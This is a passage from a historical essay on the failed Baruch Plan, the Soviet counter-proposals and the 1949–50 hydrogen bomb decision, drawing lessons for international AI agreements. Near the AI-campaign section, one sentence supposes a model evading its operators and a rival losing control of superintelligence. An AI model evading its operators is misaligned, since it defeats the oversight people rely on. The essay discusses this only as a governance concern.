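One of the ADA's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The consultants had wanted a survey too, but Baruch said explicitly that nobody could plan production fairly until it was complete. The Soviet Union would therefore have to show foreign geologists its deposits early on. Meanwhile, the United States would give delegates enough information to understand its proposals and disclose more only after governments had ratified the treaty.

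The United States would give up its bombs near the end of the plan's stages. It would stop making them and dispose of its stock when an adequate control system was operating and the punishments for violations were in place. Baruch gave no dates, and said only that the ADA's charter should fix the stages or explain how to move between them. In July Truman wrote to him that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it.

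### Gromyko's plan

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a three-page draft treaty, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Countries that signed it would promise never to use, make or keep atomic weapons. They would pass laws to punish anyone who broke the ban and destroy their existing bombs within three months, which only the United States would have had to do, since no other country had any.

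Gromyko proposed to deal with enforcement separately. The UNAEC would set up one committee on exchanging scientific information and another on ways to ensure compliance, including sanctions. He said nothing specific about inspectors, and he rejected any attempt to weaken the veto.

Eelco van Kleffens of the Netherlands answered that similar bans had failed, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a July press report in Papers Past. Thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and bacterial weapons in 1925, and all the major powers had kept researching them. At the end of the month, Gromyko complained that critics had misread him. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he said his plan also presupposed Security Council action, including sanctions if necessary. But the veto would have let any permanent member, including the Soviet Union and the United States, block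 action against itself.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Treaty and ADA first, then control in stages; American bombs go once the system works, with no date | Ban first, with all bombs destroyed within three months; controls to follow |
| Ownership | ADA manages plants that make fissile material in dangerous quantities and owns what they produce; mines may stay in other hands | No international owner |
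| Inspection | ADA staff have free access to countries and inspect whatever they license | Left for a committee to study |
| Punishment | Treaty sets penalties for five offences | Each country punishes violators under its own law; the Security Council may also impose sanctions |
| Veto | None over punishment | Kept |

The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, dismissed the Soviet proposals as "no plan at all" because they set out principles with hardly any procedure. This is a fair criticism of the control provisions. But Gromyko was more precise than Baruch about disarmament, because he named a deadline, whereas the American plan left open when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up.

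### Bikini, the technical committee and Wallace

While the delegates talked, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The Navy had anchored more than 90 target ships in the lagoon to see how a fleet would withstand atomic attack. An aircraft dropped the first bomb on 1 July. On 25 July the Navy set off the second bomb underwater, drenching most of the surviving ships in radioactive spray. The United States had invited observers from the countries on the UNAEC, including the Soviet Union. After the first test, *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, wrote that the explosion had undermined confidence in American talk of atomic disarmament.

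At a committee meeting in July, Gromyko said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He said that the importance of inspection had been exaggerated and that inspection was incompatible with the sovereignty of states. The Americans also had little freedom to compromise. On 22 August Baruch reminded his delegation that the senators Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg had been "most emphatic" about proceeding by stages, according to minutes published by the U.S. State Department.

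The commission put the political argument aside and asked its Scientific and Technical Committee whether effective control was possible. The committee considered only the technology, not what governments would accept. Its report, which went to the main working committee on 2 October, identified the points between the mine and the finished fuel where someone could divert material, but did not recommend particular safeguards. It found no basis in the available facts "for supposing that effective control is not technologically feasible".

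This finding was cautious, since it meant only that nobody had found a technical reason why control must fail. Nearly all the evidence came from two American publications, the Smyth Report and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The Soviet member called the information "limited and incomplete" and the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional". He had a point, because the United States was withholding much of what it knew about production. Even so, the report gave the delegates a common technical description, which they had lacked in June.

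In July Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, wrote to the president that the stages of the American plan were unfair. He argued that other countries would have to give up military research and reveal their uranium, while the United States kept its technical knowledge until it was satisfied with the controls. On 12 September Wallace gave a speech in New York against a hard line towards Moscow, and a few days later the newspapers printed his letter. Byrnes, who was negotiating in Paris, protested, and Truman dismissed Wallace on 20 September.

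Baruch then demanded that Wallace correct what he had written about the plan, and Wallace refused. A month later, the rabbi Abba Hillel Silver preached about the public quarrel (Silver (1946), in *The Role of America in the World Today*). Wallace was wrong if he meant that the United States alone could decide when each stage ended, since Baruch had said that the ADA's charter should settle this. But Wallace had correctly described the order in which the two countries would make their concessions.

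### Soviet concessions on inspection

The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria that their "passive defense" was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. On 29 October Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan in the General Assembly as a way to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

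American delegates replied that Molotov's own disarmament proposal did not mention international control. Cables published by the Wilson Center with Holloway's commentary show that Molotov asked Stalin on 7 November for permission to add to it permanent control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council's system, and that Stalin personally approved the wording two days later. Molotov also accepted that the veto should not apply to the inspectors' day-to-day work. On 14 December the General Assembly unanimously adopted a disarmament resolution that included much of his language.

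Both governments now said they wanted inspectors whose daily work no single country could obstruct. They still disagreed about who would own the plants, whether the ban or the controls would come first, and what would happen after inspectors found a violation.

### The vote of 30 December

The UNAEC had decided in November to report to the Security Council by the end of the year. On 5 December Baruch submitted his recommendations for the report and began pressing for a vote. Gromyko asked for more time and stopped taking part in the discussion on 17 December. The working committee approved everything except the clauses on the veto, which it left to the full commission.

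*U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), a report in the *New York Herald Tribune*, describes the commission's meeting at Lake Success, New York, on 30 December. Gromyko spoke in English and asked the commission to set the draft aside and consider Baruch's proposals item by item. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses to show how much the members agreed on, but dropped the idea. Oscar Lange of Poland said he valued the work behind the report but would abstain because the five great powers had not all agreed on some passages.

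Ten members voted for the report: the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. None voted against it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

The report recommended one treaty covering both the ban and the controls, with an international agency managing the plants that made fissile material. It did not require the agency to own mines or ore still in the ground. The UNAEC would supervise the transition and decide when each stage was complete. No country could veto the punishment of a deliberate violator, and a grave violation might also give other countries a right to defend themselves.

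Kihss was too hopeful in calling the veto "the only major item of divergence". *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent that evening, lists two further Soviet objections. Gromyko had complained that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council, and that the prohibition of atomic weapons should have come first.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on 30 December, according to the newspaper report and the Australian cable, both written that day. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) and OSTI's history both give 31 December, and some later accounts credit the vote to the Security Council. Twelve countries voted or abstained, but the Council had only eleven members. The twelfth country was Canada, which sat on the commission but not on the Council. The mistake about the date probably arose because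 the commission sent its report to the Council on 31 December.

The difference between the two bodies matters because the UNAEC could only make recommendations. Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch as U.S. Representative*, congratulated Baruch on winning "acceptance by the Commission", but the Soviet Union could still veto the report in the Council. Baruch and his staff resigned in early January and left the next round of negotiations to Warren Austin, the American representative on the Council. Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands, a quarter of the countries that had taken part in the vote, had left both bodies at the end of 1946.

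### The end of the UNAEC

The UN Security Council was still debating the report in mid-February 1947. In March it sent the matter back to the UNAEC and asked for a second report. The Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments to the first report, and in June it offered a fuller plan, with periodic inspection of nationally owned mines and plants and special investigations of suspected violations. This plan went well beyond Gromyko's three pages but still rejected international ownership, which the majority considered essential.

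The delegates made so little progress that they could not agree on what "destruction" of atomic weapons meant. The first report had called for the "disposal" of the weapons, meaning that countries would dismantle them and put the nuclear fuel to peaceful use. A Soviet amendment called for their destruction and did not mention the fuel. The American delegate objected that the fuel was the real danger, since someone could build new bombs with it. The Soviet delegate replied that nobody could discuss control of the fuel separately from destruction of the weapons.

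The second report, in September 1947, added much more detail. It described the agency as a trustee holding plants and material for all the countries that signed. The treaty would set the principles for dividing plants and stockpiles among countries, because the delegates thought the division affected world security too much to leave to the agency. Ten members approved the report, Poland abstained, and this time the Soviet Union voted against. The Security Council, busy with Palestine and Kashmir, did not consider it.

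In May 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse and asked to suspend its work. Dmitry Manuilsky, who represented the Ukrainian Soviet republic, told the UN Security Council on 22 June that the American proposal to suspend the talks was designed to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions against atomic weapons. The Soviet Union then vetoed a resolution approving all three of the commission's reports.

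That autumn the Soviet government made a concession on the order of steps, proposing that separate treaties on the ban and on controls come into force at the same time. The majority still considered the proposed controls too weak. On 4 November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, but the endorsement was not binding, and the talks continued.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The Assembly had asked the five permanent members and Canada to look for any basis for agreement. A month after Truman's announcement, they reported that they still had fundamental differences. According to the chronology that ICAAD reproduces, they reported that the majority put world security above sovereignty and the Soviet Union did the opposite. In November the Assembly suspended the UNAEC's work.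 It formally dissolved the commission in January 1952 and gave its task to a new Disarmament Commission, which also dealt with conventional weapons.

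## Why the Baruch Plan failed

Historians disagree about whether anyone could have rescued the negotiations. Some think Stalin had decided to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered. Others think Washington offered terms it expected him to refuse, or that mistrust and secrecy prevented an agreement the two governments might otherwise have reached. They also disagree about whether the veto clause, which Baruch talked about most, or the order in which each country would make concessions did the damage. The answers matter to anyone who wants a similar agreement on AI, because a leader's reluctance and a badly designed timetable need different remedies.

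### Stalin's decision to build a bomb

If Stalin had already made up his mind, Soviet bomb work should have continued regardless of events at the United Nations, and Soviet diplomats should have cared more about appearances than about a deal. The record fits both predictions. A decree put uranium work under Beria in August 1945, five months before the UNAEC existed and ten months before Baruch's speech. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States slowed its programme during the talks.

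Stalin followed the diplomacy closely. On 28 October 1946, the day before Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan in the General Assembly, he told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In December he told Molotov which phrases to insist on in an American draft resolution on disarmament. In his commentary for the Wilson Center, Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly, and a coherent counter-proposal served that purpose. He does not take Stalin's involvement as a sign that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

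Forty years later Gromyko, Stalin's negotiator, said he was sure Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb. But he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either. So Gromyko linked Stalin's decision to what Stalin expected of the Americans.

The Soviet decision to start a bomb programme does not prove that Stalin would never have traded it away, just as continued American bomb production during the talks does not prove that Truman would have refused every deal. The best test would have been an American offer to give up something substantial early, but Washington never made one. Stalin would probably have refused that too. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, did not seem to fear an arms race, and saw "scientific exchange" as a way to extract American knowledge. This is good evidence of his attitudes, but it cannot establish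 how he would have responded to better terms.

### American terms and the expectation of refusal

Two histories that Zaidi and Dafoe draw on, Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* and Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, contain evidence that American officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse the plan and were content with that. By Herken's account, Baruch's team would support only a deal that required no substantial American compromise, and lost interest in international control when the Soviets rejected the American plan. Craig and Radchenko find that American officials wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame if the talks failed. They think the Soviet government had similar motives and put forward Gromyko's plan as propaganda, without expecting anyone to accept it.

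Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope and was negotiating only for propaganda. They cite the historian Shane Maddock for the harsher view that Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy".

The Americans who expected a refusal did not necessarily want one. Oppenheimer doubted that the Soviet system could accept the plan, but still wanted to make an honourable offer. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report seems to have been written in the belief that its plan could work. Baruch and his colleagues probably thought they were offering the most the United States could safely give, and preferred no deal to a more generous one because they expected the country to stay ahead for decades. This was less cynical than making an offer designed to be refused, but the Soviet negotiators still faced a take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

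The United States also had a sincere reason not to disarm early. According to OSTI, American conventional forces were demobilising quickly while Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe, so officials saw the bomb as their deterrent. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes Truman as unwilling to give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own.

This explanation accounts for why Washington never improved its offer after June 1946, but not for why Byrnes, who had earlier hoped to use the monopoly as leverage, took a more cooperative proposal to Moscow in December 1945. According to Herken, Byrnes did so because he had found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

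### Mistrust and secrecy

Perhaps there was a plan that both the United States and the Soviet Union would have accepted, but they failed to find it. If so, support for a deal should have fallen whenever something damaged trust, and better information should have brought the two sides together.

The record supports the first prediction. News of the Canadian spy ring in February 1946 reduced support for international control among the public, officials and even scientists. Individuals also changed their minds as relations with Moscow changed. In late 1944 Stimson wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its politics in return for atomic information. By September 1945, when he was about to retire, he proposed a simple covenant in which the Soviets would not build a bomb, and the United States and Britain would share peaceful technology and promise not to use the bomb. Some who heard the proposal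 thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. By the middle of 1947 even Oppenheimer had lost hope, and he asked Frederick Osborn, then the American delegate on the UNAEC, to withdraw from the talks.

Secrecy made it hard for American officials to judge what they were being asked to give up. A military plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve, to attack 17 Soviet cities. The United States had about seven at the end of that year, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few there were. Groves's forecast of a twenty-year monopoly rested partly on his belief that the United States and its allies could buy up most of the world's good uranium ore. The buying programme was secret, so hardly anyone could challenge his reasoning.

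The second prediction fits the evidence much less well. Each side had good reason for some of its fears, and more information would have confirmed them. The Soviets were spying and building a bomb. The Americans were choosing Soviet cities to destroy, and had great difficulty finding other targets because they did not know where Soviet plants were. International inspectors would have located those plants. The physicist Skobeltsyn urged Moscow to be more positive about verification, but even he expected any control organisation to be "in reality, probably… American".

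Zaidi and Dafoe describe a trade-off between transparency and security, an idea they take from political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspection thorough enough to reassure one country may expose the other to attack. They find it hard to imagine any scheme in 1946 that would have told the Americans enough without seeming to threaten the Soviets' existence. They even suggest that reliable news of Soviet progress could have prompted an American attack. Mistrust therefore explains why support faded, but even with less secrecy there was probably no deal that both governments would have signed.

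### The veto and the order of steps

The veto was probably not the main obstacle to an agreement, although Baruch treated it as the central issue. Molotov accepted in late 1946 that no country could veto the inspectors' daily work, but the two sides remained as far apart as before on ownership and disarmament.

Several Americans thought at the time that Baruch was wrong to fight over the Security Council veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway. Wallace argued that the other signatories would then be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. They were right that a Security Council vote could not stop an army. But Baruch had insisted so often in public on removing the veto that he had little room to compromise.

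The dispute over the order of steps was more fundamental. According to OSTI's history, American officials disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered concessions on the Atomic Development Authority or on the stages. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. The Soviet Union abstained in December 1946 on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. A draft directive to Soviet diplomats in November 1948 still stated that production quotas were useless without a prohibition.

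Wallace explained the Soviet objection well in his letter to Truman. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, factories, bombers and bases. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn what it wanted and then abandon the process without losing much.

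Weak controls were an obstacle as well as the order of steps. In 1948 the Soviet government proposed that the ban and the controls begin together, but most other countries still thought its controls too weak. By then the Soviet Union was less than a year from its first test, so it may have given up little by making the offer.

### A worked example of exchange in stages

A simple example shows why the order mattered. All the numbers are invented except one, which comes from Baruch's speech. A leader has 10 bombs and makes 10 more each year. A follower is 48 months from its first bomb. They agree to exchange concessions, but either can stop at any time and keep what it has gained.

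Baruch's order takes three years:

1. In the first year the follower reveals its uranium and its plants. The leader explains some general theory, which saves the follower three months. Both continue their own programmes.
2. In the second year an international authority takes over the mines and plants, and the follower's programme stops. The leader stops making bombs at the end of the year, once the controls work.
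3. In the third year the leader dismantles its bombs, and the authority opens a plant in each country. Either country could seize its plant and make a bomb in 12 months, which is Baruch's figure.

Under Gromyko's sequence, the leading country destroys its 10 bombs in the first three months. Both countries promise not to make more, and they discuss controls afterwards.

| Order | When the deal ends | Leader's bombs | Follower's wait for a bomb | Its wait if it had never joined | Who is exposed |
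|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch | After 1 year | 20 | 33 months | 36 months | Follower, because the leader knows where its plants are |
| Baruch | After 2 years | 30 | 33 months | 24 months | Follower, which has also lost 9 months |
| Baruch | After 3 years | 0 | 12 months | 12 months | Leader, which has given up 30 bombs |
| Gromyko | After 3 months | 0 | 45 months | 45 months | Leader, until it makes new bombs |
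| Gromyko | After 4 years, if the follower cheats secretly | 0 | None | None | Leader, because the follower has the only bomb |

After one year of Baruch's sequence, the follower is three months closer to a bomb but more vulnerable to attack, because the leader now has a map of its plants. If an attack on them would set the follower back 24 months, its wait for a bomb could rise from 33 months to 57. The leader is most tempted to stop after two years, when it has 30 bombs, the follower has fallen behind, and the only step left is the leader's own disarmament.

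Gromyko's order of steps endangers the leader less in the first few months than later. The leader still has its factories and could have a new bomb within a few months, though even a short gap would matter if the follower had a larger army nearby, as the Soviet Union did in Europe. Later, with no inspectors, the follower could finish a bomb in secret while the leader kept its promise.

The example assumes a stricter sequence than some accounts of Baruch's plan do. Gosling describes an American arsenal that would shrink step by step as controls took effect, which would have left the Soviet Union less exposed. But Baruch's speech gave no schedule for such reductions and left disposal of the bombs until the controls were working.

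Smaller reciprocal steps would reduce what either country could lose at once. Suppose the two countries divide the exchange into ten rounds. In each round, the leader puts one of its ten bombs under joint seal and makes no new ones, while the follower opens a tenth of its sites. Neither starts the next round until both have finished the current one.

Suppose also that each completed round is worth 5 points to each country, and that cheating, by taking the other's concession and giving nothing in return, is worth 8 points but ends the deal. In a single exchange ten times as large, honesty earns 50 points and cheating earns 80, so both cheat. With ten small rounds, cheating in the first earns 8 points and finishing all ten earns 50, so each country does better by continuing.

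The last round is still a problem, because honesty then earns 5 points and cheating earns 8. If both countries foresee this, neither will trust the other in round ten. Round nine then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every round before it. To prevent this, the deal has to offer something that continues after the last round and that a country would lose by cheating. If a supply of reactor fuel were worth 4 points, honesty in the last round would earn 9.

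Real concessions do not divide so evenly. Giving up the leader's last bomb matters more than giving up its first nine, and revealing a few of the follower's important plants matters more than revealing all its other sites. The follower's concessions are also harder to reverse, because it cannot make a mine's location secret again, while the leader can take a bomb back out of storage. A fairer schedule might therefore begin with a freeze on making bombs, in return for limited inspection of places that are not worth attacking. A freeze would have answered *Pravda*'s complaint while leaving the United States with its existing bombs.

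The State Department briefly had a more flexible plan. In December 1945 its officials Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky proposed that work on one stage could begin before the previous stage was complete. When Byrnes presented the proposal in Moscow, he left out important passages on stages. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to restore them. Overlapping stages could have shortened the period in which only one country was exposed, but they would not have solved the problem of inspection, because the Soviet Union would still have had to let foreign inspectors in.

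### Whether better diplomacy could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe give the fullest account of what this history might mean for AI. They study the years from 1943 to 1951, mainly through published histories, and rely most on Herken. They concentrate on the United States because historians have written less about the Soviet side. Their summary gives nine lessons, each of which they support with episodes from the period:

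1. Radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is shocking enough and politics is already in upheaval. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have intruded on states much more than the UN Charter did.
2. People support or oppose control for different reasons, and they change their minds, as Stimson did.
3. Realists, who judge a policy by what it does for national power, can be crucial supporters, but they may leave quickly. Baruch and perhaps Truman are examples.
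4. Secrecy affects every part of the debate and gives power to those who control information, such as Groves.
5. Public opinion matters, even when it is inconsistent. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, but 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long.
6. Technical experts can shape policy, but politicians may dismiss them as naive. The diplomat George Kennan compared the atomic scientists' political innocence to that of six-year-olds.
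7. Governments muddle through. Bush complained in November 1945 that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized".
8. A workable scheme is hard to agree on, even when negotiators are willing to compromise.
9. Trying to cooperate has its own risks. Byrnes offended Britain and France by dealing directly with Moscow.

Zaidi and Dafoe also discuss a tenth lesson, that a preventive attack can gain support. Several American generals favoured one, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell did too, according to a member of his audience. Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States held back because the public was tired of war, the military had poor intelligence and few bombs (13 at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948), and many officials thought the country was safely ahead.

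Their main finding about the negotiations is that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were more causes than were needed to produce it. Clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They think it would have taken something much larger, such as:

- a Soviet government willing to accept a junior position, perhaps if Stalin had died in 1945
- much less conflict between the two countries in Europe and Asia
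- rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces
- leaders who were far more worried about a long arms race
- a successful American attack on the Soviet programme, or some other way of forcing it to stop.

This judgement seems right about the negotiating process. A more tactful negotiator than Baruch would still have faced Stalin's dislike of inspectors and Truman's reluctance to disarm first. The effect of a better offer is less certain, because nobody made one and the Soviet evidence is limited.

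Because the Baruch Plan is a single case, Zaidi and Dafoe rely more on how people reasoned than on the outcome. That evidence supports their lessons about secrecy and muddle well, because officials left many records of both. The eighth lesson is weaker, since one failure cannot show how often such negotiations fail. Their account is more useful for checking proposed remedies. If several causes blocked the plan in 1946, a new plan that removes only one of them may also fail.

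### Plans that fix one country's lead

*Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, a 2025 RAND study by Boudreaux and co-authors, focuses on fairness. According to Hatz, it concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because the plan looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The study predicts that rivals will see AI plans that lock in one country's technological advantage in the same way.

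Boudreaux and co-authors contrast the Baruch Plan with the NPT, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability" and see a benefit in restraint.

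This fits the worked example, in which the follower bears nearly all the early risk. But the NPT also preserved an advantage, since it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred other members from acquiring them, and most countries still joined. The argument is therefore strongest for a rival that expects to catch up. A country that doesn't expect to might accept a permanent disadvantage in return for security or access to the technology. In AI, China expects to catch up, and most other countries don't.

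The superpowers became equally vulnerable only after an arms race, in which their combined stockpiles passed 10,000 weapons by 1959. If governments wait for that kind of equality in AI, they may go through the most dangerous period with no agreement.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that a country's incentive to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next country. A small gap should make a fair exchange easier to design, because the leader would be giving up an advantage it might soon lose. But Hatz describes a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. If both points are right, a narrow lead makes a fair deal easier to design and more urgent, but leaves less time to negotiate it.

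### Campaigns for a Baruch Plan for AI

Some campaigners see 1946 as a missed opportunity that governments could take now. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which Rufo Guerreschi convened in July 2024, wants the United States and China to lead a treaty that would prevent superintelligence and grave misuse, and reduce the concentration of power and wealth. Guerreschi describes the coalition as a largely volunteer group of ten organisations and more than 40 advisers, and says it had raised $60,000. The coalition has profiled people who might influence President Trump, including JD Vance, Sam Altman and Steve Bannon, and hopes they will persuade him to lead the treaty with Xi Jinping.

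Guerreschi reasons that Trump's support is the deciding factor because Xi has repeatedly called for global governance of AI. The history gives two reasons for caution. Stalin also called publicly for strict international control while running a crash programme to build a bomb. The Baruch Plan already had an American president behind it, but Truman's interest faded within months, the kind of behaviour Zaidi and Dafoe warn of in realist supporters. The campaign does address one cause of the failure, weak commitment in Washington. Guerreschi says the coalition will use a better method of making treaties, but he does not explain in his appeal for funds what each country would give up first or how inspectors could avoid exposing military secrets.

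ControlAI, another group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, puts more weight on the design of an agreement. Its *Cold War to Code War* (2024) blames the failure of 1946 on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and recommends verification, trust-building measures and a share in AI's benefits for every country that signs. Its model is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced American-Soviet agreements in the 1970s. Each side checked the other partly by "national technical means", such as satellites, and relied less on inspectors inside the country.

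Verification from a distance would help with one of the main problems of 1946, because it reveals less than on-site inspection does. But some of ControlAI's suggestions for AI, such as outside audits and shared code repositories, could show a rival how a system works, which is much more revealing than a satellite photograph of a missile silo. SALT came after the superpowers had reached rough parity, so it is weak evidence that the same measures would have worked in 1946.

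ControlAI also calls the surrender of authority over technology "largely symbolic", but in 1946 the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its mines and plants, and the United States would have had to give up its only atomic deterrent. The proposal to share benefits is stronger, because a continuing benefit could give countries a reason to keep their promises at the last stage, as the fuel supply does in the worked example. But the Baruch Plan also offered shared benefits, and the Soviet Union still rejected it.

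Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) argues that a limited agency with specific powers may be much more feasible than one with a monopoly. It would require less of each country, which would partly answer the objections to ownership and intrusive inspection. The IAEA is a partial example, but it did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building more weapons.

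A first exchange of information on AI could avoid some of these problems if it did not require either country to give up its position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligent system. The leading country and the one behind it might therefore both gain from sharing ways to detect a model that is evading its operators. They would have to choose carefully what to share, because a method that makes a model easier to control could also make it more useful to an army.

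## The decision to build and test the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American atomic monopoly. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five commissioners, urged his colleagues to make an "intensive effort" to build a far more powerful weapon, which officials called the Super. Nobody had built one yet or was sure it would work, so governments could have agreed to stop before the weapon existed, unlike in 1946, when diplomats tried to control a bomb that had already been built.

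### How a hydrogen bomb differs from a fission bomb

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, also fuses light ones, mainly deuterium, a form of hydrogen with one neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so fusion needs temperatures of tens of millions of degrees, and the only practical way to reach them in a weapon was to set off a fission bomb beside the fuel. Designers in 1949 also expected to need tritium, a form of hydrogen with two neutrons, to help ignite the deuterium, because tritium ignites more easily.

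Fission bombs have a practical size limit because the chain reaction starts too early if designers put too much uranium-235 or plutonium in one place. The largest pure fission bomb the United States ever tested yielded about 500 kilotons (500,000 tons of TNT). Deuterium, the fuel for a hydrogen bomb, is cheap and does not react by itself in any quantity, so anyone who can ignite it can keep adding more. The AEC's General Advisory Committee (1949) wrote that the only limit on a hydrogen bomb's power was the difficulty of delivering it. Delivery by ship or submarine would remove that limit.

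The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of a bomb's yield, so the damaged area grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds, more slowly than the yield itself. A bomb 100 times as powerful destroys about 21 times the area, and one 1,000 times as powerful destroys 100 times the area. The committee gave almost the same range for the increase in area, and expected one bomb to devastate hundreds of square miles.

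### The General Advisory Committee's report

Oppenheimer chaired the committee, which advised the AEC on science. Eight of its nine members, including Fermi, Conant and the physicist Isidor Rabi, met on 29 and 30 October. They wanted the AEC to study ways of producing more fissile material, and they favoured "boosted" fission bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes the fission more efficient. But none of them would endorse a high-priority programme to build the Super.

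They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but only a full test would show whether a design worked. They were also unsure whether the Super would destroy a given area more cheaply than fission bombs, and they knew of no civilian use for it.

The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex stating that "a super bomb should never be produced" because it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from starting their own, and that the United States could answer a Soviet Super with its large stock of atomic bombs. They hoped that American restraint would set an example.

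Fermi and Rabi used stronger moral language in their minority annex, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more flexible. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop the weapon. They wrote that existing instruments could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

The majority's plan had an obvious weakness, since it required nothing of the Soviet Union and relied on Stalin being impressed. Oppenheimer had trouble explaining it at the 1954 hearing that ended with the loss of his security clearance. He said the committee had told the AEC that its opposition could not be permanent. But according to TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he conceded that the annex he had signed opposed the whole programme and not only a crash effort.

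### The case for building and Truman's decision

The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez joined Strauss in lobbying for the Super, as did Senator McMahon, who sent Truman a 5,000-word brief. Teller had told Fermi in 1945 that if the weapon was possible, scientists could delay it only by some years. Recent events helped their case. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York (1975) recalls the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Berlin blockade and the communist victory in China.

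The AEC normally decided on new weapons itself after consulting the Defense Department, but it told Truman that it could not resolve this question alone, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Its commissioners opposed the Super by three to two. Truman then asked for advice from Acheson, now secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence; and Lilienthal, who now chaired the AEC.

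The Joint Chiefs of Staff had more influence on Truman. They argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that American abstention would not stop anyone else from building it, though they did not ask for a crash programme. Acheson agreed that the Soviets were probably going ahead, and could not see why Oppenheimer and Conant expected them to follow an American example of restraint.

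On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They nodded, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice". He announced only that the AEC would "continue its work" on all kinds of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort to develop it.

Truman had to choose between building the hydrogen bomb and unilaterally giving it up. In an account for The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, a later presidential adviser, thought Truman chose correctly between these options. But nobody showed Truman Fermi and Rabi's idea of a mutual pledge not to build the bomb. The two physicists did not lobby for it, and according to the magazine's review of Bundy's later book, scientists both for and against the bomb ignored the idea.

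Secrecy also kept the debate narrow. The opponents' argument depended on the United States having enough fission bombs to deter an attack, yet George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, did not know how many there were. The press began to discuss the issue seriously only in mid-January, and Truman hurried his decision to avoid being pressured by public debate.

The Baruch Plan may have made a simpler agreement harder to propose. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any plan less binding than the existing American one would cause too much argument to win approval in time. After three years of insisting on strict international inspection, officials could not easily suggest a deal that needed no inspectors.

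### The 1952 panel and the proposed test ban

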